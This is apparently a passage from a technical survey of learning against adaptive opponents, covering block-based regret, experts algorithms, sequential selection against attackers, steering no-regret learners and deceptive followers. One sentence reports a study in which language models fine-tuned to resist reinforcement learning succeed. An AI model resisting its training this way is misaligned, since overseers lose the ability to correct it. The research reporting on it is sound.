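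Blocking increases regret in two main ways. First, the underlying algorithm plays only T/τ rounds, so its regret is about √(T/τ), but each of those rounds lasts τ real rounds, so the total is τ × √(T/τ) = √(τT). Second, the first m rounds of every block may reflect the opponent's reaction to the previous block, and each can distort the comparison by at most 1, or mT/τ in total. Rounds left over after the last full block add at most τ. The table shows the sum of these three terms for T = 1,000,000 and m = 1.

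| Block length τ | √(τT) | mT/τ | Total, including leftover rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3,200 | 100,000 | 103,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 1,000 | 32,000 | 1,000 | 34,000 |

Short blocks waste time on transitions, and long blocks leave the algorithm too few blocks to learn from. The best block length grows as T^(1/3) and total regret as T^(2/3), which matches the lower bound for switching costs up to logarithmic factors. Regret also increases with the memory length m. With m = 30, the best block length is about 1,500 rounds and total regret is about 60,000.

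The bound also grows with the number of actions: with the standard algorithm EXP3 and its constants, the bound for m = 1 is about 43,000 for two actions and 220,000 for 50. Rates for other kinds of decision problem are worse than T^(2/3). For example, Arora and colleagues obtain T^(4/5) when the learner picks a point from a continuous range and the losses are convex.

Blocking is easy to compute and works in a single unbroken run. The learner needs to see only its own payoffs and to know roughly how long the run will last. The guarantee fails if a block is no longer than the opponent's memory, and it is only relative to keeping one action forever. If a strict check after a lenient one earned 0.5 instead of 0.2, alternating would earn 0.65 a day, more than either check alone, but blocking would not find this plan unless the designer listed it as a separate action.

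### Trying strategies for longer and longer

A learner that does not know how many past rounds its opponent reacts to can test strategies for longer and longer stretches. The experts algorithm that de Farias and Megiddo published in 2003 does this with a given list of strategies, called experts, which can be anything from "always strict" to another learning algorithm. In phase i of play, it picks a strategy at random with probability 1/i, and otherwise picks the one with the highest average payoff so far. It follows a strategy for one round the first time it picks it, two rounds the second time, and so on. The average includes only payoffs the strategy earned while in use, with no estimate of what it would have earned against the opponent's other moves.

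Suppose a learner in the earlier prisoner's dilemma plays in phases against tit-for-tat, switching between always cooperating and always defecting after each phase. In a defecting phase it earns 1 in the first round, before the opponent retaliates, and 0.2 in each later round. In a cooperating phase it earns 0 in the first round and 0.6 in each later round. Defecting looks better in phases of up to three rounds, and cooperating looks better in longer ones. With four rounds, cooperating averages 0.45 a round and defecting 0.4. An algorithm that minimizes external regret would keep defecting.

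De Farias and Megiddo prove that, against any opponent, this algorithm's long-run average payoff is at least as high as the average each strategy on the list earned in the phases when it was in use. If one of the strategies is the safest way to play the game, the learner therefore does at least as well as safe play. Against a *flexible* opponent, they prove the stronger result that the learner matches what the best strategy would have earned if used alone from the start. An opponent is flexible if a strategy's average payoff settles at the same level, and at a guaranteed speed, whatever happened before. Opponents with a short memory usually qualify, and so do those that give old rounds less and less weight. The partner that outwaits every learner is not flexible, because no single guaranteed speed holds for all its possible pasts.

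Convergence can be extremely slow, because a strategy that looks bad early on gets another trial only when the algorithm explores. De Farias and Megiddo's follow-up, *Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoffs for Experts Algorithms in Reactive Environments*, compares other exploration schedules. The table considers a learner with two strategies, one of which shows its merit only in a trial of at least 30 days. For four of the schedules, it gives the expected time until that strategy gets such a trial.

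| Probability of exploring in phase i | Phases | Days |
|---|---|---|
| 1/i | about 10²⁶ | about 10⁵¹ |
| 1/√i | about 950 | about 420,000 |
| 10% in every phase | about 600 | about 160,000 |
| 100% until the trials are long enough | about 60 | about 930 |

Phases with the other strategy take up most of the time and grow to hundreds of days each. Exploring first is the fastest by far, but the learner then misses any later change in the opponent's rule. Exploring at a constant rate detects such changes but causes a small permanent loss. De Farias and Megiddo also consider phases of a fixed length, which avoid the wait but leave an error that no amount of data removes, just as blocks shorter than the opponent's memory do.

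The 2004 paper also drops the requirement of flexibility. The standard for each strategy is only the reward it can secure whatever has happened before, so a learner that has already made an irreversible mistake can still meet it. The method is simple to run without resets or knowledge of the opponent, provided that the list of strategies is short and contains a good one.

### Opponents that behave like small machines

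A learner can do better than any fixed list by learning the opponent's rule and planning against it, provided the rule is simple enough to learn. *Efficient Algorithms for Learning to Play Repeated Games Against Computationally Bounded Adversaries* (Freund, Kearns and colleagues, 1995) studies opponents that are finite machines. The machine has n states, each with its own probability of playing 1 rather than 0, and the learner's move determines the next state. The attacker in the defender's example is a machine with two states, one for each possible check the day before. An attacker who remembers ten days may need 1,024 states.

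Against a machine like this, some repeating cycle of moves is always optimal, and a learner that knows the machine can find the cycle efficiently. The hard part is learning the machine in one unbroken run. Homing sequences work when each state has one fixed output, but with random outputs the same state can look different on each visit. Freund and colleagues nevertheless prove that a learner can play almost optimally in any such game after a number of rounds polynomial in n, if a random walk reaches all the machine's states quickly. Without that condition, a combination lock can again force the learner to play exponentially many rounds.

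Freund and colleagues prove that if the machine also moves between its states at random, finding an approximately optimal strategy is PSPACE-complete, even for a learner with a complete description of the machine. The problem is then as hard as any that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, and almost certainly needs exponential time. *Constant-Memory Strategies in Stochastic Games* (Zhu and Lin, 2026) also examines how hard it is to compute a best response to an opponent that randomizes over several short-memory strategies.

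Freund and colleagues also study opponents whose rules are short to write down but would need enormous machines. In a game they call contract, the learner earns 1 when both sides sign and 0 otherwise. One opponent signs only if, on at least one of certain earlier days, it signed and the learner did not. Suppose those days are two and three days ago. A learner that signs every day soon earns nothing, because there is never a day when only the opponent signs. A learner that signs every other day keeps the opponent signing every day and earns an average of 0.5 a day. Their algorithm works out the relevant delays from the opponent's early moves, then alternates between holding back and signing. It earns at least half of the best possible payoff. Accurate prediction alone is not enough against this opponent, because the learner must sometimes hold back to keep it signing.

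CMLeS, which Chakraborty and Stone published in 2014, is an algorithm for learners that don't know what kind of opponent they face. It comes close to the best response if the opponents' memory is below a known limit, and it reaches a Nash equilibrium in self-play. Against all other opponents it earns almost its *security value*, what the learner could guarantee itself against the worst possible opponent. The designer has to set the memory limit. Chakraborty (2014), in *Convergence, Targeted Optimality and Safety in Multiagent Learning*, suggests a very large limit as a precaution when the true one is unknown. But in a game with two players and two actions each, a memory of ten rounds already allows about a million different histories.

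### Consistent opponents in Markov games

In games with many states, the learner has too many policies to try each one for a block of episodes. Nguyen-Tang and Arora avoid this by assuming a *consistent* opponent. If two sequences of learner policies prescribe the same actions in a certain state at a certain step, a consistent opponent behaves the same way in that state at that step under both sequences, whatever the learner does elsewhere. In the earlier game with five states, five steps and two actions, the learner has 34 million policies to choose from. If it keeps each policy for long enough, it needs to know only 50 reactions, one for each combination of state, step and action.

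Even a self-interested opponent may not be consistent when its decisions depend on one another. Suppose a thief must pass a gate and then a vault, and the defender strengthens only the check at the vault. A sensible thief stops trying the gate, which is inconsistent because the defender's behaviour at the gate hasn't changed. The algorithms still work if the opponent is only roughly consistent, but the regret then includes a term proportional to both the number of episodes and the size of the inconsistency.

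Their first algorithm, OPO-OMLE, is for opponents that react only to the learner's current policy. Like UCRL2, it counts how often each state followed each combination of actions. It also keeps a set of plausible opponent reactions for every state, step and action of the learner. A reaction stays in the set as long as it fits the opponent's recorded moves almost as well as the best-fitting one. To evaluate a policy, the algorithm works backwards from the last step, assuming the most favourable plausible reaction at each state and adding a bonus for rarely observed transitions. It then plays the policy with the highest estimated value for one episode and updates its records.

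The algorithm is therefore optimistic about both the environment and the opponent, and an episode that yields less reward than predicted corrects its estimate of one or the other. Its regret bound over T episodes is about H³S²AB + √(H⁵SA²BT), where B is the number of actions available to the opponent. In the game with 34 million policies and two actions for the opponent, the bound becomes nontrivial after about 9,000 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. A method that treated every policy as a separate action would need at least 34 million episodes.

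OPO-OMLE may change its policy after every episode, which does no harm if the opponent has forgotten the previous policy. But an opponent that reacts to the last m policies still responds partly to the old policy for up to m − 1 episodes after each change. APE-OVE, the algorithm for this case, therefore rarely changes policy. It works in epochs and keeps a list of policies that may still be the best. In each epoch, it goes through every combination of step, state and pair of actions, and does the following for each.

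1. It picks the listed policy that seems most likely to reach that combination.
2. It plays this policy for m − 1 warm-up episodes and discards the results, so that the opponent's reaction can settle.
3. It keeps playing the same policy for a fixed number of further episodes and records what happens.

At the end of the epoch, the learner removes every policy whose optimistic value is clearly below that of the best one. The recorded trials get longer with each epoch. In the small game above, a run of ten billion episodes has five epochs, with trials of about 10,000, one million, 10 million, 32 million and 56 million episodes. The learner changes policy about 500 times in all. If the opponent reacts to the last 31 policies, the warm-up takes only 15,000 episodes.

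The regret of APE-OVE also grows with √T, but with much larger constants, which depend on the smallest positive probability with which any policy reaches any state and action. If that probability is 1%, the bound guarantees nothing in the small game until about 290 million episodes. Trying each of the 34 million policies for 31 episodes would take about a billion episodes, so the advantage is modest. It grows quickly with the size of the game, because the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states and steps, while the bound grows only polynomially. Nguyen-Tang and Arora suspect that the dependence on rare states is unavoidable but haven't proved it.

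Both algorithms require episodes that restart from the same state. The learner must see the opponent's actions and have a set of possible reactions that includes the true ones. APE-OVE also needs the length of the run and an upper limit on m. Neither algorithm is practical, because choosing the policy with the highest optimistic value requires searching the whole set of policies. Nguyen-Tang and Arora treat information rather than computing time as the main limit, and leave an efficient version as an open problem.

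### Why √T doesn't contradict the lower bound

APE-OVE achieves √T regret by requiring a stationary opponent, whose reaction rule never changes. If the rule can change, regret against an opponent that penalizes switching must grow at least as fast as T^(2/3), even though that opponent has a shorter memory than those APE-OVE can handle.

The proof of the lower bound needs losses that rise and fall together over time. *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir, 2013) found the same T^(2/3) rate for losses that may drift, and Dekel and colleagues later extended it to losses that stay between 0 and 1. A stationary opponent can't produce such a pattern, because the same recent policies always draw the same reaction. Results still vary by chance, but they don't drift over time. So the defender can use the strict check for 1,000 days and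 the lenient one for the next 1,000, then compare the averages, having switched only once.

A defender can therefore count on the faster rate only if the background level of attacks is steady. If fraud comes in waves, the T^(2/3) rate applies, even if fraudsters always react to the defender in the same way.

### When the state is hidden

APE-OVE also requires the learner to see the state and the opponent's moves. In the setting of Arora (2026), the learner sees neither and has to fit a joint model of the environment and the opponent to its own signals, which mix the effects of both. Arora proves that the equations for these signals split into one factor that depends only on the environment and another that depends only on the opponent's reaction, so the learner can estimate each separately.

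The algorithm runs in epochs, and epoch e lasts at most 2^e episodes, not counting the warm-up. At the start of an epoch, it finds the model that best explains all the data so far and keeps every model that explains them nearly as well. It then chooses the policy with the highest reward predicted by any of these models. It plays that policy for m − 1 warm-up episodes, which it discards, before it starts recording. After each recorded episode, it compares how well the data fit the model that predicted the high reward and the model that now fits best. If the first model fits too much worse than the second, the epoch ends immediately.

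Arora proves that without this test, the algorithm can stay with a bad policy for a constant share of the run. The algorithm favours models that predict good results in situations the data haven't yet covered, and late epochs are very long. Epoch 20 can last more than a million episodes. Suppose the chosen model predicts a breach in 1% of episodes under the new policy, but breaches happen in 20%. Each episode then adds 0.43 on average to the evidence against the model, measured as a log-likelihood ratio. If the test's threshold is 50, the epoch ends after about 120 episodes.

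Smaller errors take longer to detect. If the model predicts 19% instead of 20%, the evidence takes about 156,000 episodes to reach the same threshold, but the policy falls short of its predicted result by only 0.01 per episode. The evidence grows with the square of the error, so an error that goes undetected for n episodes can be at most about 1/√n, and the total shortfall is at most about √n. This is the source of the √T in the final bound. A million episodes contain at most about 20 full-length epochs, and few enough epochs end early that their warm-up losses stay below the main term.

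The regret grows as √(dT), ignoring other factors, where d measures how many times the learner can be surprised before it knows the models well. A matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can improve this dependence on d and T, even against an opponent that always plays the same move in a game with no hidden states. But in the tabular case, d grows exponentially with the number of consecutive signals the learner needs to tell two environments apart. With five states, five steps, two actions and two possible signals for each side, and a window of three signals, the formula for d gives at least 32,000.

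Arora's conditions are demanding:

- The learner must know m and must have a class of models that contains the truth about both the environment and the opponent.
- The opponent's reaction must vary smoothly with the learner's policy, as it appears from the opponent's side.
- Signals must reveal enough about the hidden state within a short window, and every sequence of signals must have at least a small probability under every model.

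The learner doesn't need to know the length of the run in advance, but it does need resets between episodes. An extension covers opponents whose memory fades. The guarantee is in terms of episodes and doesn't cover computing time, and searching over all pairs of policies and plausible models would be infeasible in all but very small games.

### Strategies that respond to the history of play

Liu and colleagues study one repeated game with no episodes or restarts, and they give three ways to keep their measure, repeated policy regret, low. It compares the learner with strategies that react to the history of play. According to Liu and colleagues, *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) compared the learner only with constant actions, and its guarantee required opponents that hardly react to recent play.

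The main obstacle is that a learner that adjusts its strategy in small steps can get stuck at a solution that is best only among its neighbours, because the probability of a history is the product of the probabilities of all the moves that led to it. Liu and colleagues first assume an optimization oracle, a subroutine that always finds the best solution. With this oracle, the learner can keep repeated policy regret low under the earlier conditions on slow change and forgetting. Nobody knows an efficient oracle of this kind, so this result mainly shows that the conditions are sufficient.

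Their second algorithm uses a local measure, in which the alternative differs from the learner's strategy in only one round at a time. This makes the problem linear in each round's strategy, so the learner can improve by ordinary gradient steps. It keeps a probability for each action after each possible recent history, moves these probabilities a little in the direction that would have lowered its loss, and adjusts them so that they still satisfy the condition on forgetting. This is easy to compute if the histories are short. In a game with two players and two actions each, taking account of five rounds multiplies the error term by 4⁵, or about 1,000, so the bound is meaningful only after about a million rounds of play. The bound also includes a permanent error of about 0.1. Taking account of ten rounds reduces this to 0.01, but the learner must then play about a trillion rounds.

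The theorem's condition on forgetting is very strict. With two players, no history, however recent, can change the probability of any of the opponent's moves by more than about an eighth. An opponent that cooperates with probability 0.5 after one history must cooperate with a probability between 0.44 and 0.56 after every other. Tit-for-tat, which Liu and colleagues use to motivate their measure, violates this condition completely. Like adaptive Markov coarse regret, the local measure would not count the gain from two strict checks in a row.

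The third algorithm minimizes repeated policy regret itself and allows opponents to react much more strongly. Each player's strategy may depend only on the last M rounds and must give every action at least a small probability after any history. A tit-for-tat player that moves at random in one round out of ten would meet both conditions. The opponents' strategies must also change slowly over time.

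This algorithm treats the last M rounds as the state of a Markov game. It adjusts the long-run frequency of each combination of history and moves, and the learner computes its strategy from these frequencies. The average loss is a weighted sum of the frequencies, so the learner no longer gets stuck when it improves in small steps. But the frequencies also depend on the opponent's strategy, which the learner doesn't control and sees only after the round. If the learner used the opponent's strategy from the previous round, small errors would accumulate and eventually dominate the result. Liu and colleagues instead add a constraint that pulls the opponent's part of the frequencies towards its actual behaviour, and they prove that the remaining mismatch stays limited.

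To bring average regret down to ε, the run must last about Δ/ε⁴ rounds, where Δ is the total amount by which the opponents' and the alternative's strategies change. For ε = 0.1 and Δ = 10, that is 100,000 rounds, ignoring constant factors. If the opponent keeps changing at a constant rate, Δ grows in proportion to the length of the run, so running longer doesn't lower the bound on average regret. The computation is manageable for short memories. With a memory of five rounds in a two-player game with two actions each, there are only 1,024 possible histories.

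The information these algorithms need is harder to obtain than the computing power. Both of the practical algorithms update using the opponent's complete strategy for the round just played, which is the probability of each move after every possible history. A programmer can read this strategy from a simulated opponent, but a real attacker reveals only one move per round, in response to the one history that occurred.

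## Results on opponents that watch the learner and use what they see

A real attacker hides its strategy but can usually see what the defender does. When the defender tries a new check, the defender learns how well it works and the attacker learns what it has to get around. An opponent can use this knowledge to fix a weakness just before the learner relies on it. If the opponent also knows the learner's algorithm, it can steer the learner into choices that suit the opponent.

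### Why the learner must hide when it stops testing

Suppose a new check stops 80% of attacks, and the defender wants to adopt it only if it stops at least 70%. If attackers never changed, the defender could run trials until there was enough evidence and then adopt the check. Lyu and Xu (2026), in *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent*, study this decision when the opponent learns from the trials. The learner plays practice games with a strategy, and after each game it can continue, select the strategy for the next game, or abstain. Practice games give no reward, so only the strategy's chance of winning the next game matters, whereas policy regret would count the rewards from all the games.

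Lyu and Xu require two guarantees. No matter how the opponent adapts, the learner must rarely select a strategy whose chance of winning has fallen below the target. And if a strategy's chance of winning starts well above the target and falls slowly, the learner must nearly always select that strategy within a fixed number of games. The second guarantee rules out a learner that always abstains, which would meet the first. The opponent can adapt in almost any way, except that once a strategy's chance of winning has fallen below the target, it can't rise above it again while the learner keeps using that strategy. This assumption seems reasonable for attackers, who rarely forget a way around a check.

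No learner can meet both requirements if it decides when to stop from the shared history alone. Suppose the defender adopts the check once the check has stopped 20 attacks. Attackers who know this rule can use their old method until it has failed 20 times, then switch to a new one. The defender's evidence is accurate, but it doesn't show whether the check will stop the next attack.

The proof generalizes this example. Attackers who switch behave like attackers who never change until the defender stops, so the defender adopts the check equally often against both. Adopting it is always a mistake against attackers who switch, so a defender that limits such mistakes to 5% also adopts the check at most 5% of the time when it works. Tossing a coin at the end to decide whether to adopt the check doesn't help, because the attackers still know when the decision comes.

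The defender therefore has to choose when to stop partly at random, keep the random part secret, and spread the probability over many possible moments. If it had a 10% chance of adopting the check right after the 300th attack, attackers could switch methods at that moment and cause a mistake 10% of the time. If the chance at any one moment is limited to 5%, the defender needs at least 19 possible moments to reach a 95% chance of adopting a good check.

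### A secret threshold

Lyu and Xu's solution, the Sequential Private Accumulated-excess Rule (SPAR), works like a gambler who bets a small stake on each game and saves part of the winnings.

1. Before the first game, the learner draws a secret number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely.
2. It starts with a small stake, which is also the stake's upper limit.
3. After each win it multiplies the stake by a number slightly above 1, and after each loss by a number below 1.
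4. Whenever the stake exceeds its limit, the learner moves the excess into savings.
5. It selects the strategy as soon as the savings reach the secret number. If that hasn't happened after a fixed number of games, it abstains.

For a target of 0.7 and a margin of 0.1, Lyu and Xu's proof multiplies a stake by 1.036 after a win and by 0.917 after a loss. At a win rate of 70%, the bet is fair, since 0.7 × 1.036 + 0.3 × 0.917 ≈ 1. At a lower win rate the stake shrinks on average, and at 80% it tends to grow.

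The savings equal the probability that the learner has already selected the strategy. If they are 0.4, for example, 40% of the possible secret numbers are below that value. Because the stake is limited to 0.035, a single win adds at most 0.00125 to the savings, so the opponent can't find a moment when the learner is likely to stop.

Once the opponent pushes the win rate below 70%, every further bet loses on average. From then on, the savings can grow on average by no more than the remaining stake plus a small gain from the game in which the win rate fell. SPAR limits the stake so that this total is at most the tolerated error rate. A mistake happens only if the secret number falls within this last increase in savings, so with a tolerance of 5%, the probability of a mistake is at most 5%.

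### The price of the guarantee

In a test against an unchanging opponent, evidence accumulates with each game. Statisticians measure it with a likelihood ratio, which compares how well two win rates explain the results. To limit mistakes to 5%, the learner needs a ratio of about 20, whose natural logarithm is about 3. Each game adds roughly Δ²/(q(1 − q)) to this logarithm, where q is the target win rate and Δ is the margin above it. With q = 0.7 and Δ = 0.1, each game adds about 1/21, so the learner needs about 63 games.

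Against an opponent that may adapt, the same evidence can be out of date by the next game. In SPAR, each unit of the logarithm adds only about ε, the tolerated error rate, to the probability of selecting the strategy, so the learner needs about 1/ε units to make selection nearly certain. For a tolerance of 5%, that is 20 units, or about 420 games. The number of games grows as 1/ε instead of log(1/ε), and Lyu and Xu prove that no method can avoid this.

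The table repeats the calculation for stricter tolerances. Its last column shows the most the win rate can fall per game for the 0.1 margin to last until the test ends.

| Tolerated error rate | Games if the opponent never changes | Games if it may adapt | Largest fall in win rate per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 63 | 420 | 0.00024 |
| 1% | 97 | 2,100 | 0.000048 |
| 0.1% | 145 | 21,000 | 0.0000048 |

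These figures indicate only scale, since the proven limits are 1/16 and 65 times the formula. At this target, those limits cover only margins up to 0.0375. With the multipliers above and a stake limit of 0.035, a check that kept stopping 80% of attacks would need about 2,700 games to bring the savings to 1. On average, though, the defender would adopt the check well before that.

The learner needs these extra games even if its opponent never adapts, because it can't tell that the opponent isn't adapting. If the opponent adapts faster than the limit in the last column, no number of games is enough. A defender that tolerates one mistake in a thousand would need a check that attackers learn almost nothing from.

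The guarantee also covers only the next game, so a defender that adopts a check for a year has no assurance from the second day on. It holds only if the opponent does not find out that practice has ended. A company that tests a fraud filter on 1% of its customers and then extends it to everyone would reveal this.

### Choosing among several strategies

Verifying every candidate in full would take many games, and when several strategies exploit the same weakness, using one makes it harder for the others to exploit. Lyu and Xu's procedure, Screen-then-SPAR, therefore tests the candidates briefly in turn, with longer tests in each round, and runs SPAR only on the first one that passes. Ignoring constants, their formula gives about 1,800 games for ten candidates in the example above, compared with 4,200 for ten full verifications.

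In one simulation, only one of four strategies started with a win rate above the target of 0.60. Its win rate soon fell from 0.80 to 0.62, then slipped to 0.59 between its 55,000th and 65,000th use. A standard binomial test used its whole budget of 96,000 games and selected this strategy in almost 95% of runs, but only after its win rate had fallen below the target. A likelihood-ratio test that could stop early selected it before then in 80% of runs. Screen-then-SPAR did so in 94.5%, after about 15,000 games on average.

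Lyu and Xu also used recorded matches of rock-paper-scissors between 21 people and a bot. The bot counts how often the player repeats their last move, changes to the move that beats it, or changes to the move it beats (after rock, these are rock, paper and scissors). It predicts that the player will follow the habit with the highest count, and plays the move that beats the predicted one. Lyu and Xu took the bot's counts after round 100 of each match and had their method play against the bot from then on, with the three habits as its candidate strategies. The human records therefore supplied only the starting points.

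Against this bot, one of the three habits wins every round until its count catches up with the leading one, so each use brings it closer to failing. At a target of 0.55 with 80 more rounds available, Screen-then-SPAR selected a strategy that still met the target in 8.81% of replays, after 72.9 rounds on average. The likelihood-ratio test did so in 4.76%, after 77.4 rounds. With 200 rounds available, Screen-then-SPAR's rate fell to 1.55%, and the other methods always abstained. Its first test of a strategy took 32 rounds instead of 2, which gave the bot more time to learn.

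Screen-then-SPAR did better than the other methods at all eleven targets from 0.50 to 0.60, but it abstained most of the time. The abstentions fit the theory, since verifying even a strategy that wins every round takes about 24 games at this target, again ignoring constants, and few of this bot's weaknesses last that long. In a second study, using recordings of AI coding agents under a monitor that grew stricter, mistaken selections also stayed within the 5% tolerance.

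### Exploiting a known learning rule

*Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) studies a repeated game in which the opponent knows that the learner keeps its external regret low. Under mild conditions, the opponent can earn almost its *Stackelberg value* per round against any such learner. This value is the most it could earn per round by announcing a fixed strategy, possibly a randomized one, before the learner chooses its best reply.

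The opponent can do even better against many common algorithms. Deng and colleagues consider *mean-based* learners, which nearly always play the action with the best total so far. This class includes multiplicative weights and the usual versions of EXP3. In their example, the learner chooses between Left, Mid and Right. Each cell below gives the opponent's payoff, then the learner's.

| | Learner: Left | Learner: Mid | Learner: Right |
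|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent: Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Opponent: Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The opponent would like to play Bottom while the learner plays Right. But if it announces that it will play Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Mid, and the opponent gets −2. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, no reply gives the opponent more than 0 on average. Its Stackelberg value is 0.

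Now suppose the opponent announces nothing and plays Top for 500 rounds, then Bottom for 500. The learner keeps a running total of what each action would have earned and plays the action with the highest total.

| After round | Left's total | Mid's total | Right's total | Learner has just been playing | Opponent's earnings so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left | 0 |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | Left | 0 |
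| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | Right | 900 |

During the first half, the opponent makes Mid's record so bad that it takes the whole second half to recover. Left loses its small lead within 50 rounds, and the learner then plays Right for 450 rounds while the opponent earns 2 a round. The opponent's average is 0.9 a round, and it would approach 1 if Left's bonus were smaller.

The learner can't tell from its regret that anything is wrong. It has earned 0 in total, and no single action would have earned more, so its external regret is zero. Its policy regret is also zero because the opponent fixed its schedule in advance. The opponent doesn't have to watch the learner during the game, since the same schedule works against every mean-based algorithm.

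*Swap regret*, a stricter measure, detects the problem. It measures, for each action, how much more the learner would have earned by playing a different one in every round where it chose that action. In the 450 rounds in which the learner played Right, Mid would have earned 450. Deng and colleagues prove that an opponent can't beat its Stackelberg value by a lasting margin against a learner with low swap regret, and a standard method converts an algorithm with low external regret into one with low swap regret. The same limit holds for any learner with low external regret if the learner has only two actions or if the two sides' payoffs always add up to the same number.

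*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) explains that the opponent's extra gain can take a very long time to disappear, and that low swap regret isn't enough to protect the learner in games with several moves or private information. Even if the opponent is held to its Stackelberg value, the learner doesn't necessarily do well, because that value may already be high.

Private information matters in auctions, for example, where the seller doesn't know what an item is worth to the buyer. According to *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (2026), Braverman and colleagues showed in 2018 that a seller can take almost all the gains from trade when the buyer uses a mean-based learning algorithm.

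Deng and colleagues treat the opponent's task as a control problem in which each of its moves shifts the learner's totals. They left open how to find the best sequence of moves. *A Controllability Perspective on Steering Follow-the-Regularized-Leader Learners in Games* (2026) applies this approach to a broad family of algorithms that includes multiplicative weights. These learners are easy to steer because they treat the opponent's moves as signals from the environment and don't model what produces them. *No Coin Left Behind* (2026) studies the same family in games where one side's gain is the other's loss. In these games, an opponent can't gain an amount proportional to the number of rounds, but one that foresees the learner's moves may still gain a smaller surplus.

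An opponent that doesn't know the learner's payoffs has to experiment first. In *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners*, Handina, Li and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier proof that, against some learners, finding a nearly optimal fixed strategy takes exponentially many rounds in the number of the opponent's actions. They show that in many games an accurate simulator of the learner reduces this to a polynomial number. An attacker with a copy of the defender's fraud filter could therefore practice against it with resets, which the defender lacks. But a simulator may be wrong, and they also prove that, in general, no method guarantees both a near-Stackelberg payoff when a prediction of the learner's payoffs is accurate and low regret when it isn't.

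*Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (2026) describes a non-hostile form of steering, in which a mediator guides players with recommendations and payments and reserves some rounds for learning about the players.

A learner can also work against its own training. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) found that language models fine-tuned to resist reinforcement learning can do so, and that current frontier models can reason about resisting it when they know enough about their training.

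### Opponents that pretend to be someone else

A learner that studies its opponent gives the opponent a reason to mislead it. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a ranger who can patrol only one of two areas each day and a poacher who chooses one to attack. The poacher loses 1 if caught. The value of a successful attack depends on black-market prices, which the ranger doesn't see. In some periods the poacher is type A and gains 3 in area 1 but only 1/3 in area 2. In others the poacher is type B and gains 1 in either area. The ranger gains about 1 for a catch and loses 1 otherwise.

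Against type A, the best plan is to patrol area 1 three-quarters of the time. The ranger then earns 0.5 a day on average and the poacher earns nothing. Against type B, the best plan is to split the time evenly, and both sides earn 0.

To find out the type, the ranger could patrol area 1 on 60% of days and see where the poacher goes. An honest type A attacks area 1, and an honest type B attacks area 2. But a type A poacher can imitate type B by attacking area 2 during the test, which lowers the poacher's average payoff by 0.8 a day, from 0.6 to −0.2. The ranger then concludes that the poacher is of type B and splits the patrols evenly. After that, the poacher attacks area 1 and earns 1 a day instead of 0, while the ranger earns 0 instead of 0.5.

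More data of the same kind wouldn't help the ranger, because the poacher behaves consistently. The ranger has to make the disguise less rewarding. Gan and colleagues do this by having the ranger patrol area 1 very slightly more than half the time whenever the poacher seems to be of type B. A real type B then prefers area 2, so a type A who wants to keep up the disguise must go there too, and would lose about a third of a point a day. Type A now does better by behaving honestly. The change lowers the ranger's payoff against real type B poachers by 0.005 a day, but if both types are equally common, the ranger's average rises from 0 to about 0.25.

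This works only if the ranger knows the possible types and how common they are. Even then, Gan and colleagues prove that finding the best plan, or one guaranteed to come close, is NP-hard in general. The problem becomes tractable if the ranger may choose at random among several plans for each apparent type and requires that no type gains by pretending. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (2020) studies the opponent's problem of finding the best outcome it can trick the learner into.

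Deception can also help both sides. In a prisoner's dilemma where the learner commits first, the opponent might pretend to prefer mutual cooperation. Gan and colleagues point out that if the learner believes this and commits to cooperating, both can end up better off than if they had both defected.

### Detecting an optimizer from its choices

An opponent may not know the learner's goal, or whether the learner optimizes anything at all. Economists faced a similar problem with shoppers and developed *revealed-preference* tests for it. Suppose a shopper has 10 dollars to spend on apples and bread each day.

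| | Price of an apple | Price of a loaf | Shopper 1 buys | Shopper 2 buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 | 2 | 4 apples, 3 loaves | 2 apples, 4 loaves |
| Tuesday | 2 | 1 | 3 apples, 4 loaves | 4 apples, 2 loaves |

On Monday, Shopper 2 could have bought Tuesday's basket for 8 dollars and had money left over, so it must prefer Monday's basket. But on Tuesday, Monday's basket would also have cost only 8 dollars, so it must prefer Tuesday's. No consistent preference in which more is always better explains both choices. Shopper 1 passes the test, because each of its baskets would have cost 11 dollars on the other day.

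With more days, the test looks for contradictions along longer chains of choices. A theorem that Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 says that this is all there is to check. If a finite record contains no such contradiction, some utility function, which gives every basket a score, explains all the choices as the best affordable ones. To check this, the observer looks for two numbers for each day k, a score φₖ and a positive weight λₖ, such that for every pair of days

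φₛ ≤ φₖ + λₖ × (cost of day s's basket at day k's prices − cost of day k's basket at day k's prices).

This is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. Each solution yields a utility function that fits the record. Usually many functions fit, but together they limit what the shopper could buy at new prices. Passing on a short record is weak evidence, since careless choices can pass by luck.

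*Identifying Cognitive Radars* (Krishnamurthy, Angley and colleagues, 2019) applied the test to radars that adjust their settings to the situation. Vikram Krishnamurthy's later monograph, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025), gives the example of a radar that tracks several drones. The drones vary how erratically they fly, which in the model changes the price of the radar's time on each one. The drones estimate how the radar divides its time and test whether its choices fit a utility function. If the choices fit, the drones' operator can predict how the radar will respond to new manoeuvres and interfere with the radar.

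An attacker could study a defender in the same way, by varying its mix of attacks and watching where the defender puts its effort. The attacker would need to know the defender's budget constraint and observe its choices fairly accurately, although statistical versions of the test allow for noisy observations. Researchers also run revealed-preference tests on language models, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that the results depend on the prompt, the model and its version.

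### Hiding at a cost

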